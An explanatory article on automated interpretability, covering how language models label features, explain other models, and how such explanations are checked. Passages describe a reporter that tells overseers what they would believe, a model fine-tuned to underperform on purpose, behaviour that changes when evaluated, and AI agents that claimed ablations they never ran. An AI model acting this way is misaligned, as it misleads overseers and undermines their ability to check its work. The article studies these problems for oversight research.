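# Can AI systems interpret other AI systems? What automated explanations show about a model's reasoning

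## Three things an explanation of a model can mean

Interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. In recent years, researchers have used other AI systems for part of this work. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can suggest what some part of another network responds to. It can also describe a network's internal state in a sentence, run experiments on the network, or explain its own answers. The model under study is the target model, and the one that writes the explanation is the interpreter model. The two may be copies of the same network.

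How much to trust an explanation of a model depends on what it explains, and people use the word "explanation" for at least three different things. Telling them apart requires a rough picture of what the model does between receiving a question and answering it.

### From text to answer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, which is how the position of the "=" in "36+59=" comes to hold anything about 36 or 59. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the list that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the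 field, therefore write the state after layer ℓ as a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (what attention adds) + (what the MLP adds)

The list h_ℓ is the model's activation at that layer and token. The model converts the last layer's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, and an experimenter can alter it like any other input. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives models column-by-column addition, changing the incoming carry but keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed. An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

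The MLP computes with neurons, single units whose values change with the input. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them, an arrangement called superposition. This is still a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons responded to several unrelated concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

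So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, in effect a pattern across many neurons, that stands for one concept. The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary D. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where almost all the numbers in z are zero. Training minimizes

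‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

in which the squared term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the λ term penalizes switching on many features at once. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. A person, or increasingly another language model, has to read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, and the fit can be loose. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, included in their "Michael Jordan" group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

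### Reasons, contents and mechanism

Suppose a model has answered 95 to "36+59", and someone wants to know why.

An explanation of a model can mean the reasons the model itself states. The evidence for these is the text of its reply when asked for them. Any user can get such a self-explanation, because it requires no access to the network's internals.

Or they might want to know what information a particular activation contains. Researchers commonly test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations alone. If a probe can correctly predict whether a sum involves a carry, even for sums that weren't in its training data, then the activation contains enough information to determine this. Careful researchers also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from the original, because a flexible enough classifier can memorize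 almost anything.

Or they might want to know which internal parts of the model produced 95, what each part did, and what it passed on to the next. This is a mechanistic explanation, and it rests on interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation or component made to see how the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, report an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The change suggests that the model was using the Texas features to reach its answer,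 and that they weren't just a side effect of reading "Dallas".

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The same study gives an example in which the model's stated reasons and its mechanism differ. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59, in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to say briefly how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9.

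To find the mechanism, they built a replacement model in which 30 million features take the place of the MLPs. The features came from a method similar to a sparse autoencoder, trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. For a single prompt, they could then trace which features fed which, from the answer back to the input. The resulting map is called an attribution graph, and for 36 + 59 it shows parallel routes. One route estimates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another route handles only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feeding one for "the sum ends in 5". (Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the circuit in more detail, also identify a route of intermediate precision.) Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. No step carries a 1, and none needs to, because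 the approximate sum already includes what the ones digits contribute.

The feature for "6 plus 9" behaves like an entry in a memorized addition table, and the network needs some such step because of how its units work. A unit fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A unit that detects "the sum is 5" would have to fire for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4. Its combined input on the first pair of sums equals its combined input on the second pair, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. If both right sums are above the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must be too. The network therefore can't get from the two numbers to their sum in one step, so it goes through narrower combinations first.

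The graph describes the stand-in, so on its own it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself, setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the approximate route mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the final 8 one would get from 9+9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact digits. The experiments support the separation of the two routes well, but the graph does not predict the exact digit a damaged circuit will produce.

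The same feature also does the same job in text that poses no arithmetic problem, which is perhaps more persuasive. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a journal citation, where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. Replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about 36 reached the "=" position, but not why. For the smaller research model that Ameisen and colleagues also studied, their best stand-in predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes.

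Work on other models gives broadly similar results. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for separate digit positions, with the carry apparently handled elsewhere. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies in which large pretrained models rely on heuristics rather than a right-to-left carry, but finds that a small model trained only on multiplication, with a suitable format, does build an internal representation of the carry. Researchers therefore have to check each network separately to find out whether it carries the 1.

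### Right about the sum, silent about the mechanism

Before tracing anything, one could have guessed at several mechanisms that would output 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions that the model might have memorized an enormous table of sums or might follow the longhand method. The parallel routes are a third possibility. A model using any of the three could still describe carrying the 1 when someone asks how it got the answer.

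A probe would not distinguish them either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes for carries on a different model doing three-digit addition. Guessing would have scored 50%; the probes began to improve around layer 14 and were close to 100% by layer 19. If someone got the same result from Haiku, it would be correct, but it would not mean that Haiku carries. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" already implies that the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a probe could read the carry from it even if no later step uses that fact. Similarly, the probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered the correct result from a model's activations 80% to 90% of the time in the best layers. This is good evidence that the activations contain the answer, but little evidence of how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses" a property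 among the claims that probing cannot support, and recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those with interventions.

Terms like "carry" can be useful even for describing a network that may not carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers a model's internal carry from its mistakes, counting a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an invented one. This classifies the errors neatly, but it would do the same for any mechanism whose errors tend to be off by one.

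The model's own statement is correct as arithmetic, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that this is the right standard. On its view, explaining an answer means justifying it, and tracing activations is a different activity, one that human brains can't perform on themselves either. That seems fair for a pupil who wants to learn addition. But people also use self-explanations to debug a model, or to judge whether it had an acceptable reason for a decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that these uses assume some causal link between the computation that made the decision and the later, separate computation that writes the explanation. More transcripts will not establish that link, because when an explanation omits something known to have changed the answer, the text looks the same whether the later computation never used that factor or used it without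 naming it.

In standard terms, an explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader and faithful if it matches what produced the output. Haiku's account is entirely plausible but only partly faithful. The network has a part that combines a final 6 with a final 9, so "added the ones" has some basis, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying or to summing the tens separately.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku wrote this because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process in which nobody demonstrated the steps. This is likely, but it is an inference, because the graph they report for the conversation traces the answer 95 and not the sentence about carrying. The example is also a single sum, and asking for a brief reply tends to encourage the textbook explanation. Larger experiments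 are needed to tell whether models generally state their real reasons.

A self-explanation would be more valuable if it drew on privileged access, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. The carry story shows no sign of this, since anyone who went to school could have written the same sentence from the question and the answer. Even a correct description would now need careful interpretation, because a model trained after March 2025 may have read about this example. A better test compares explainers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than a different model can. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence so far to be mixed, with privileged access possible for some tasks but far from reliable.

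### Why use AI to interpret AI

Interventions may give the best evidence, but a model has too many parts for people to test them all by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Naming 30 million features at one minute each would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, and the resulting list would not explain how the features interact.

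The interactions are harder still to understand. Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but what remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding one such circuit took a few hours of work for prompts of only tens of words, while the chains of thought of current models run to thousands. It suggested that AI assistance might help people keep up. AI systems were already naming features by then, and Barez and colleagues now describe some automation as necessary.

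Automation makes explanations easy to produce but leaves open which of the three questions they answer. An interpreter model learned to write from much the same human text as Haiku did, so if it were shown a sum and its answer, it would very probably write about carrying the 1 too. It could write explanations like this for millions of components before anyone checked them. An explanation becomes mechanistic when it correctly predicts what an intervention on the target model will do.

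## Theoretical arguments: what an AI interpreter could and could not achieve in principle

Theory can answer some questions about AI interpreters without experiments. It bears on how capable an interpreter has to be, how much searching a mechanistic explanation takes, and whether training can make an interpreter honest. Most of the arguments are valid, but several prove less than people often think.

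### Must the interpreter be as capable as its target?

Explaining a computation mechanistically usually doesn't require being able to perform it. Someone who didn't know the capital of Texas could still have run the intervention that tied Haiku's answer "Austin" to its Texas features. So even if a model can find mathematical proofs that no weaker system could, it doesn't follow that a weaker interpreter can't explain how the model finds them.

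But they would have needed the concept of Texas to name the features, so the case for weaker interpreters depends partly on shared representations. Networks that learn from similar data may represent the world in similar ways, whatever their size. Barez and colleagues list this idea, called universality or the Platonic representation hypothesis, among the field's core hypotheses. If it holds, a small model already has many of a large model's concepts and can name a feature mostly by matching it to one of them. It is least likely to hold for concepts that only the larger model has learned, which are the ones people most need help interpreting.

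*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a reason why a target model could rely on concepts that the interpreter has no word for. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, can build kinds of understanding that a human-understandable process of scientific inquiry would not reach with similar computing resources. The interpreter would probably describe such a concept with the nearest word it has.

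The other argument for weaker interpreters is that checking an explanation is often easier than producing it. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* develops a research proposal from this idea. AI agents would invent new interpretability methods, and developers would reward them when the methods help with tasks whose answers are hard to predict but easy to check. One such task is predicting which of a set of examples would improve a model most if it trained on them. Brute force finds the true answer once, and a very simple program can then check any number of predictions against it. The proposal excludes tasks in which another model judges the answer, because the agents would learn to exploit the judge's biases. It also concedes that methods found this way might not detect a model scheming towards a long-term goal, if the goal extends far beyond any input in the training tasks. Even if the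 optimization works, the paper puts the chance of fully decompiling the network into terms people share at only 5%.

A checker can also confirm everything an explanation claims and still miss what it leaves out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) therefore judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert, such as a doctor using a medical model, notice when something is wrong. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers should assess reasoning models partly by how well weaker models can use their chains of thought, since safety monitoring increasingly depends on it.

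Developers often avoid the capability gap by using a copy of the target model as the interpreter. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares three methods that turn activations into text, two of which use fine-tuned copies. A copy removes the difference in capability, but it starts with whatever flaws the developers were hoping to find, and it may not be able to put into words what the target represents. An equally capable interpreter therefore still needs to be tested, and a weaker one can achieve a lot if its claims come with testable predictions.

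### Searching for the right circuit

Mechanistic explanations often take the form of a circuit, a set of neurons that together carry out some behaviour. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, any of which might be the circuit someone is looking for. With 10 neurons there are 1,024 candidates, which a laptop can test instantly. At a billion tests per second, testing every subset would take 13 days for 50 neurons, 36 years for 60, and about 40 trillion years for 100. Language models have millions of neurons, so testing every subset is not feasible for them.

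Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid this search. They studied MLPs on their own. For many of the questions interpretability researchers care about, the answer is no, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. (This is the famous question of whether P equals NP, and few computer scientists think it does.)

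Their basic problem is to find, for a network M and one input x, a circuit C of at most u neurons that produces the same output on its own, C(x) = M(x). This problem is NP-complete. Finding such a circuit may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed one by running it once on x. So an explanation of a single answer is easier to check than to find.

Finding a circuit is harder if it has to match the network on every possible input, which means finding a circuit C such that C(x) = M(x) for all x. With 20 binary inputs, checking one candidate may require going through more than a million cases. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The argument that relies on explanations being easy to check therefore fails, in general, for explanations of how a model behaves on all inputs.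 Adolfi and colleagues think this partly accounts for "interpretability illusions", circuits that match a model on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

The problem remains intractable for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that changes the output when an experimenter replaces its activations with those from another input. Replacing activations in this way is one of the most common interventions in the field.

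But some questions are easy, such as which neurons fire above a threshold on every example in one set and stay below it on every example in another. A program can test each neuron separately, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. A label like "responds to Texas" answers roughly this question. A program can therefore easily compute what single neurons respond to, but finding which neurons jointly produce an answer is hard.

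Adolfi and colleagues also find an easy version of the circuit problem itself. It asks for a circuit that reproduces the output on x and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons from the full network one at a time until the output is wrong. The circuit just before the last deletion is a solution, because it still gave the right output and removing one more neuron broke it. For 100 neurons this takes at most 100 tests instead of 10³⁰. However, all the other neurons in the circuit could be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, which removes components one by one, gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind.

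These hardness results apply to any interpreter, human or artificial, so they are no argument for doing the work by hand. They also concern all possible networks, including ones an adversary could construct to be as confusing as possible, while training might produce only networks with structure that makes them easier to explain. The proofs also rule out fast methods that fail on only a small number of cases, but those cases still range over networks that nobody would train. In practice, NP-complete problems are often manageable. A program can translate the single-input versions into satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and existing solvers handle many large satisfiability problems well.

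Adolfi and colleagues mention the possibility of convenient structure, but say the evidence so far is against it. A claim to have found the smallest circuit, or one that holds for all inputs, therefore seems to need an unusually good argument, unlike a claim to have found some circuit that works for one prompt.

### Several explanations for one network

Even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single explanation of a network. For example, a network could take two binary inputs and output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden unit, u, fires when at least one input is 1, and another, v, fires when both are. The output unit fires when u − v is greater than 0.5.

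One could describe the output unit as computing either "u and not v" or "u differs from v". Both descriptions are correct for all four possible inputs, because none of them produces the only state on which the descriptions disagree, u = 0 and v = 1. In this case, an experimenter can decide between them by intervening to force u to 0 and v to 1. Then u − v is −1 and the network outputs 0, which matches "u and not v", whereas "u differs from v" would give 1.

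Interventions don't always show which explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations that fit the same small network. In one test, they swapped part of the network's activations between inputs and counted how often the output changed as a candidate algorithm predicted. Several algorithms got perfect scores. A single algorithm could also match several parts of the activation space equally well, so people who agreed on what the network computes could still disagree on where it does so.

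Larger models have the same problem in a less exact form. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that researchers can find different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

One reply is that uniqueness is the wrong requirement. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let people manipulate it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends that researchers measure their progress on concrete tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. There is little reason to choose between two explanations that give the same results for everything anyone wants to do with the model.

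This reply is good when the aim is control and the tests cover the intended use. It is weaker when people rely on an explanation in untested situations, which is often why they want one. For example, a model's refusals might be explained by the topic of the request or by signs that the model is being evaluated. Both explanations might fit every laboratory experiment but predict different behavior after release.

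In practice, an interpreter model usually returns one fluent explanation without showing how many others would fit equally well. Its output would be more informative if it also included the best alternative and an experiment that would distinguish the two.

### What the model knows and what people would believe

Training an interpreter to report what it finds creates a separate problem from finding an explanation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates the machinery to protect a diamond. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans by looking at the predicted footage.

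In one thought experiment, an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show if a plan is carried out. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake image of it. The predicted footage would show nothing wrong, but to predict it correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

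They therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They can only reward answers they can grade, so they train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's state and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and reports that. They would answer the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal as follows.

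| Case | Truth | Human belief | Direct translator | Human simulator | Usable for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give identical answers on every training case. They therefore have identical loss, and the training data don't favor the honest one. Adding cases of undetectable tampering wouldn't help, since people would label them wrongly. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator loses reward on those 20 and the human simulator loses none.

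The argument is valid, and its premises are modest. It assumes that people supply the labels, that training depends only on the answers, and that the model represents something people can't observe. It shows that good performance in training doesn't guarantee an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the honest reporter or the human simulator. The predictor already represents where the diamond is, so reading that off might be the easiest thing to learn. On the other hand, its internal concepts may be so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than imitating a person.

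Rewarding a reporter for using more of the predictor's state does not guarantee that it will answer honestly. The reward would work against a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions from that state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a dishonest reporter could still earn it, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the scenarios that a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers would depend on the state but would not report what the predictor knows.

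Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy their supervisors' errors. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on standard language tasks. It recovered much less when learning to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. These results are encouraging for the direct translator, but recovering half the gap falls well short of a guarantee. The experimenters also had correct answers to compare with, which the vault's developers lack.

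An interpreter model that learns from explanations written by people or other models is in the reporter's position, and can be in a worse one. If its training examples explain sums like 36+59 by carrying the 1, an accurate description of Haiku's parallel routes would count as a mistake. Interventions give better training data because their results don't depend on what anyone believes about the model, but they can only cover cases that someone can set up.

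### When activations can beat the transcript

An interpreter may learn to write what a reader would believe anyway, so what could it add to the text of the conversation? Denamganaï answered this in October 2026 with a framework from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop shared signals. A speaker sees an activation and describes it in words. A listener, who can't see the activation, must use the description to pick the true account of the model from several candidates.

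Let T be the transcript up to some point, h an activation that the model computes at that point, Z the interpreter's description of h, and Y a fact that someone wants to know. The mutual information I(Y;T) measures how many bits the transcript reveals about Y on average, and H(Y) is the total uncertainty about Y. If the transcript settles the fact, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T) = H(Y)

The model computes the activation from the transcript, and the interpreter writes its explanation from the activation. Neither step can add information about a fact such as "the user is asking about trademarks", so an ideal reader of the transcript will always judge that fact at least as well as a reader of the activation.

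Reading activations can reveal more than reading the transcript when a fact about the model depends on its weights, the transcript doesn't settle it, and the reader doesn't already know the weights. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned one of two otherwise identical models to underperform on purpose, and both give the same wrong answer to the same question. The transcripts are identical, so they contain 0 bits about which model is which. The activations depend on the weights as well as the text, so they could contain the full 1 bit needed to tell the models apart.

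Someone who knows a model's weights, as its developers do, can compute the activations from the transcript by running the model again, so the activations give them no additional information. But mutual information doesn't measure how much computation a fact takes to derive. A fact that is easy to read from an activation might be impractical to derive from the weights and the text. For developers, then, the advantage of activations is mostly that the model has already done that computation.

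Denamganaï also proves that a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score, however high, cannot guarantee that its descriptions are true when read as English. This kind of interpreter pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and the score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. If the first model swaps "Texas" and "California" throughout its descriptions and the second swaps them back before rebuilding, the rebuilt activations and the score stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong about every case involving either state. The same holds for any consistent relabelling. The score may still correlate with the truth of the descriptions in the autoencoders that training produces.

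In Denamganaï's experiments, listeners had to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives that changed one or two claims. Each listener was scored on a scale from 0%, the baseline with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. A language model reading the transcript scored 92% to 100%. The same model reading an autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for one target model and about 25% for another. The transcript was bound to do better here, because the accounts described the conversation itself. A second test is more worrying because it concerned something the transcript doesn't settle, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A probe could find this in the activations, yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In theory, an interpreter could reveal more than the transcript does, but these interpreters showed little of that advantage.

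### Who checks the interpreter?

Suppose an interpreter reports that a target model has no hidden goals. To rely on the report, people need a reason to believe the interpreter is accurate, but it is also a network that nobody fully understands. If they use another model to check it, they need a reason to trust that model too, and so on.

Additional checkers help if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each independently miss 10% of false explanations, both will miss only 1%. But if they are copies of one model, or were trained on the same text, they may miss the same 10%, in which case adding more of them achieves almost nothing.

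The problem has already come up in practice. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about using AI agents for this research, presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks whether automated studies follow their plans and whether their results reproduce and generalize. Some agents claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what changes), but the code showed that they had not. The speaker argues that automating interpretability won't advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too, and that the tools for evaluating the evaluators don't exist yet. Still, reading and rerunning the code was enough to expose the missing ablations, so the regress can stop wherever a mechanical check is available.

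A formal proof is the most demanding check of this kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks get 99.92% of cases right. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to.

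The method combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a proof that, for any network of this type, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. An explanation of the mechanism is used only to make the program faster, and the program assumes the worst possible values for everything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a weak guarantee but never to a false one, even if it comes from an unreliable interpreter model.

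Without any explanation of the network, one can run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Knowing that attention and copying are separate and that the order of the numbers hardly matters, one need only examine sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Using the rest of the mechanism reduces the computation further. Gross and colleagues report the following averages.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
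|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Examine sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening the bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs that need even less computation guarantee much lower accuracy, although the networks themselves are no less accurate. Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that the explanation fitted more closely, so the guaranteed accuracy can also be used to score the explanation.

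The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is small errors that no explanation covers. These errors may largely cancel out in the real network, but unless a proof can establish this, its bound has to allow for them combining in the most damaging way. If every layer could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst case after 50 layers would be 117 times the original error. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their single-layer model. When they simplified several of its matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

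The proofs also have a limit that better mathematics would not remove, because they concern accuracy on a precisely defined task, and nobody has a comparable definition of "has no hidden goals". Gross and colleagues suggest that language models may require heuristic guarantees about typical cases instead of worst-case bounds. Those might scale further, but someone would again have to judge whether the heuristic can be trusted for a given network.

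## AI-written labels for neurons and features, scored by prediction

Nobody can yet write such a proof for a large language model, so researchers mostly use an easier method and test AI-written explanations by prediction. If a label describes a neuron correctly, a reader who has only the label should be able to guess which words the neuron fires on.

### Explain, simulate, score

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure that can run without people. Their target was GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their interpreter was GPT-4. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*, they ran the target on 50,000 texts and picked out the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts with the neuron's activations marked on the tokens,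 and wrote a short label. A second GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and a text without activations, and predicted the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they don't track it at all.

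Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" mainly when the word follows "don't" or "won't". (Leo Gao, of the OpenAI team, found a "don't stop" neuron in the original project.) The test text is "Don't stop at the stop", with each word counted as one token, and there are two candidate labels.

| | Don't | stop | at | the | stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
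| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Predicted from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the averages gives −2, 6, −2, −2, 0 for the neuron and −4, 6, −4, −4, 6 for the broad label. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 8 + 36 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 60. The squares add up to 48 for the neuron and 120 for the broad label, so the broad label scores 60/√(48 × 120) = 0.79. The same calculation for the narrow label gives 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97.

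The better label scores higher only because the text contains a second "stop". If the last word were "light" and the neuron did not activate on it, both labels would lead to the same predictions and score a perfect 1. Predicting 10 where the true value is 8 would not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The research group EleutherAI uses a similar feature to show that simulation scoring favours labels that are too broad.

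A label's score depends heavily on which texts are used to test it, because neurons fire rarely and a handful of random texts may not activate the neuron at all. OpenAI's released scores come from ten texts per neuron, five on which it fires strongly and five chosen at random.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher, but OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. The average score was 0.147 in the layer the team used for comparisons. Human labels were better than GPT-4's. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, or when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them. Scores fell sharply as the target model got larger, which was discouraging for using the method on frontier models. These numbers are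 out of date, because both the interpreter and target models have changed a lot since 2023.

### Why one neuron might need several labels

The standard explanation for the low scores was that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain why a network might have such neurons.

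Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network needs to represent three concepts, say cats, cars and Tuesdays. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the two products and treats a negative sum as zero. When only cats are present, the activation is (1, 0). The result is 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two concepts, which counts as zero, so the network has stored three concepts in two neurons without confusing them. If cats and cars appear together, the result for each is only 0.5. If all three concepts appear, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0). This method therefore works best for concepts that seldom occur together, which tend to be unrelated. The second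 neuron, for example, is high for cars and low for Tuesdays, and no sensible short label covers both.

If language models often represent concepts as patterns across many neurons, single neurons are the wrong things to label. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. The explanations for these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in the same layer. The search selected directions for high scores, so some of the gain was guaranteed, but the result was consistent with the theory. Much of the field later labeled the features of sparse autoencoders instead and scored the labels in much the same way.

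### Labels that score well and are wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of OpenAI's best labels, all with scores of at least 0.8, for two kinds of error. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 generate 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

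On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that their labels picked out, and the labels covered 50% of the tokens on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But among these top labels, those with higher scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

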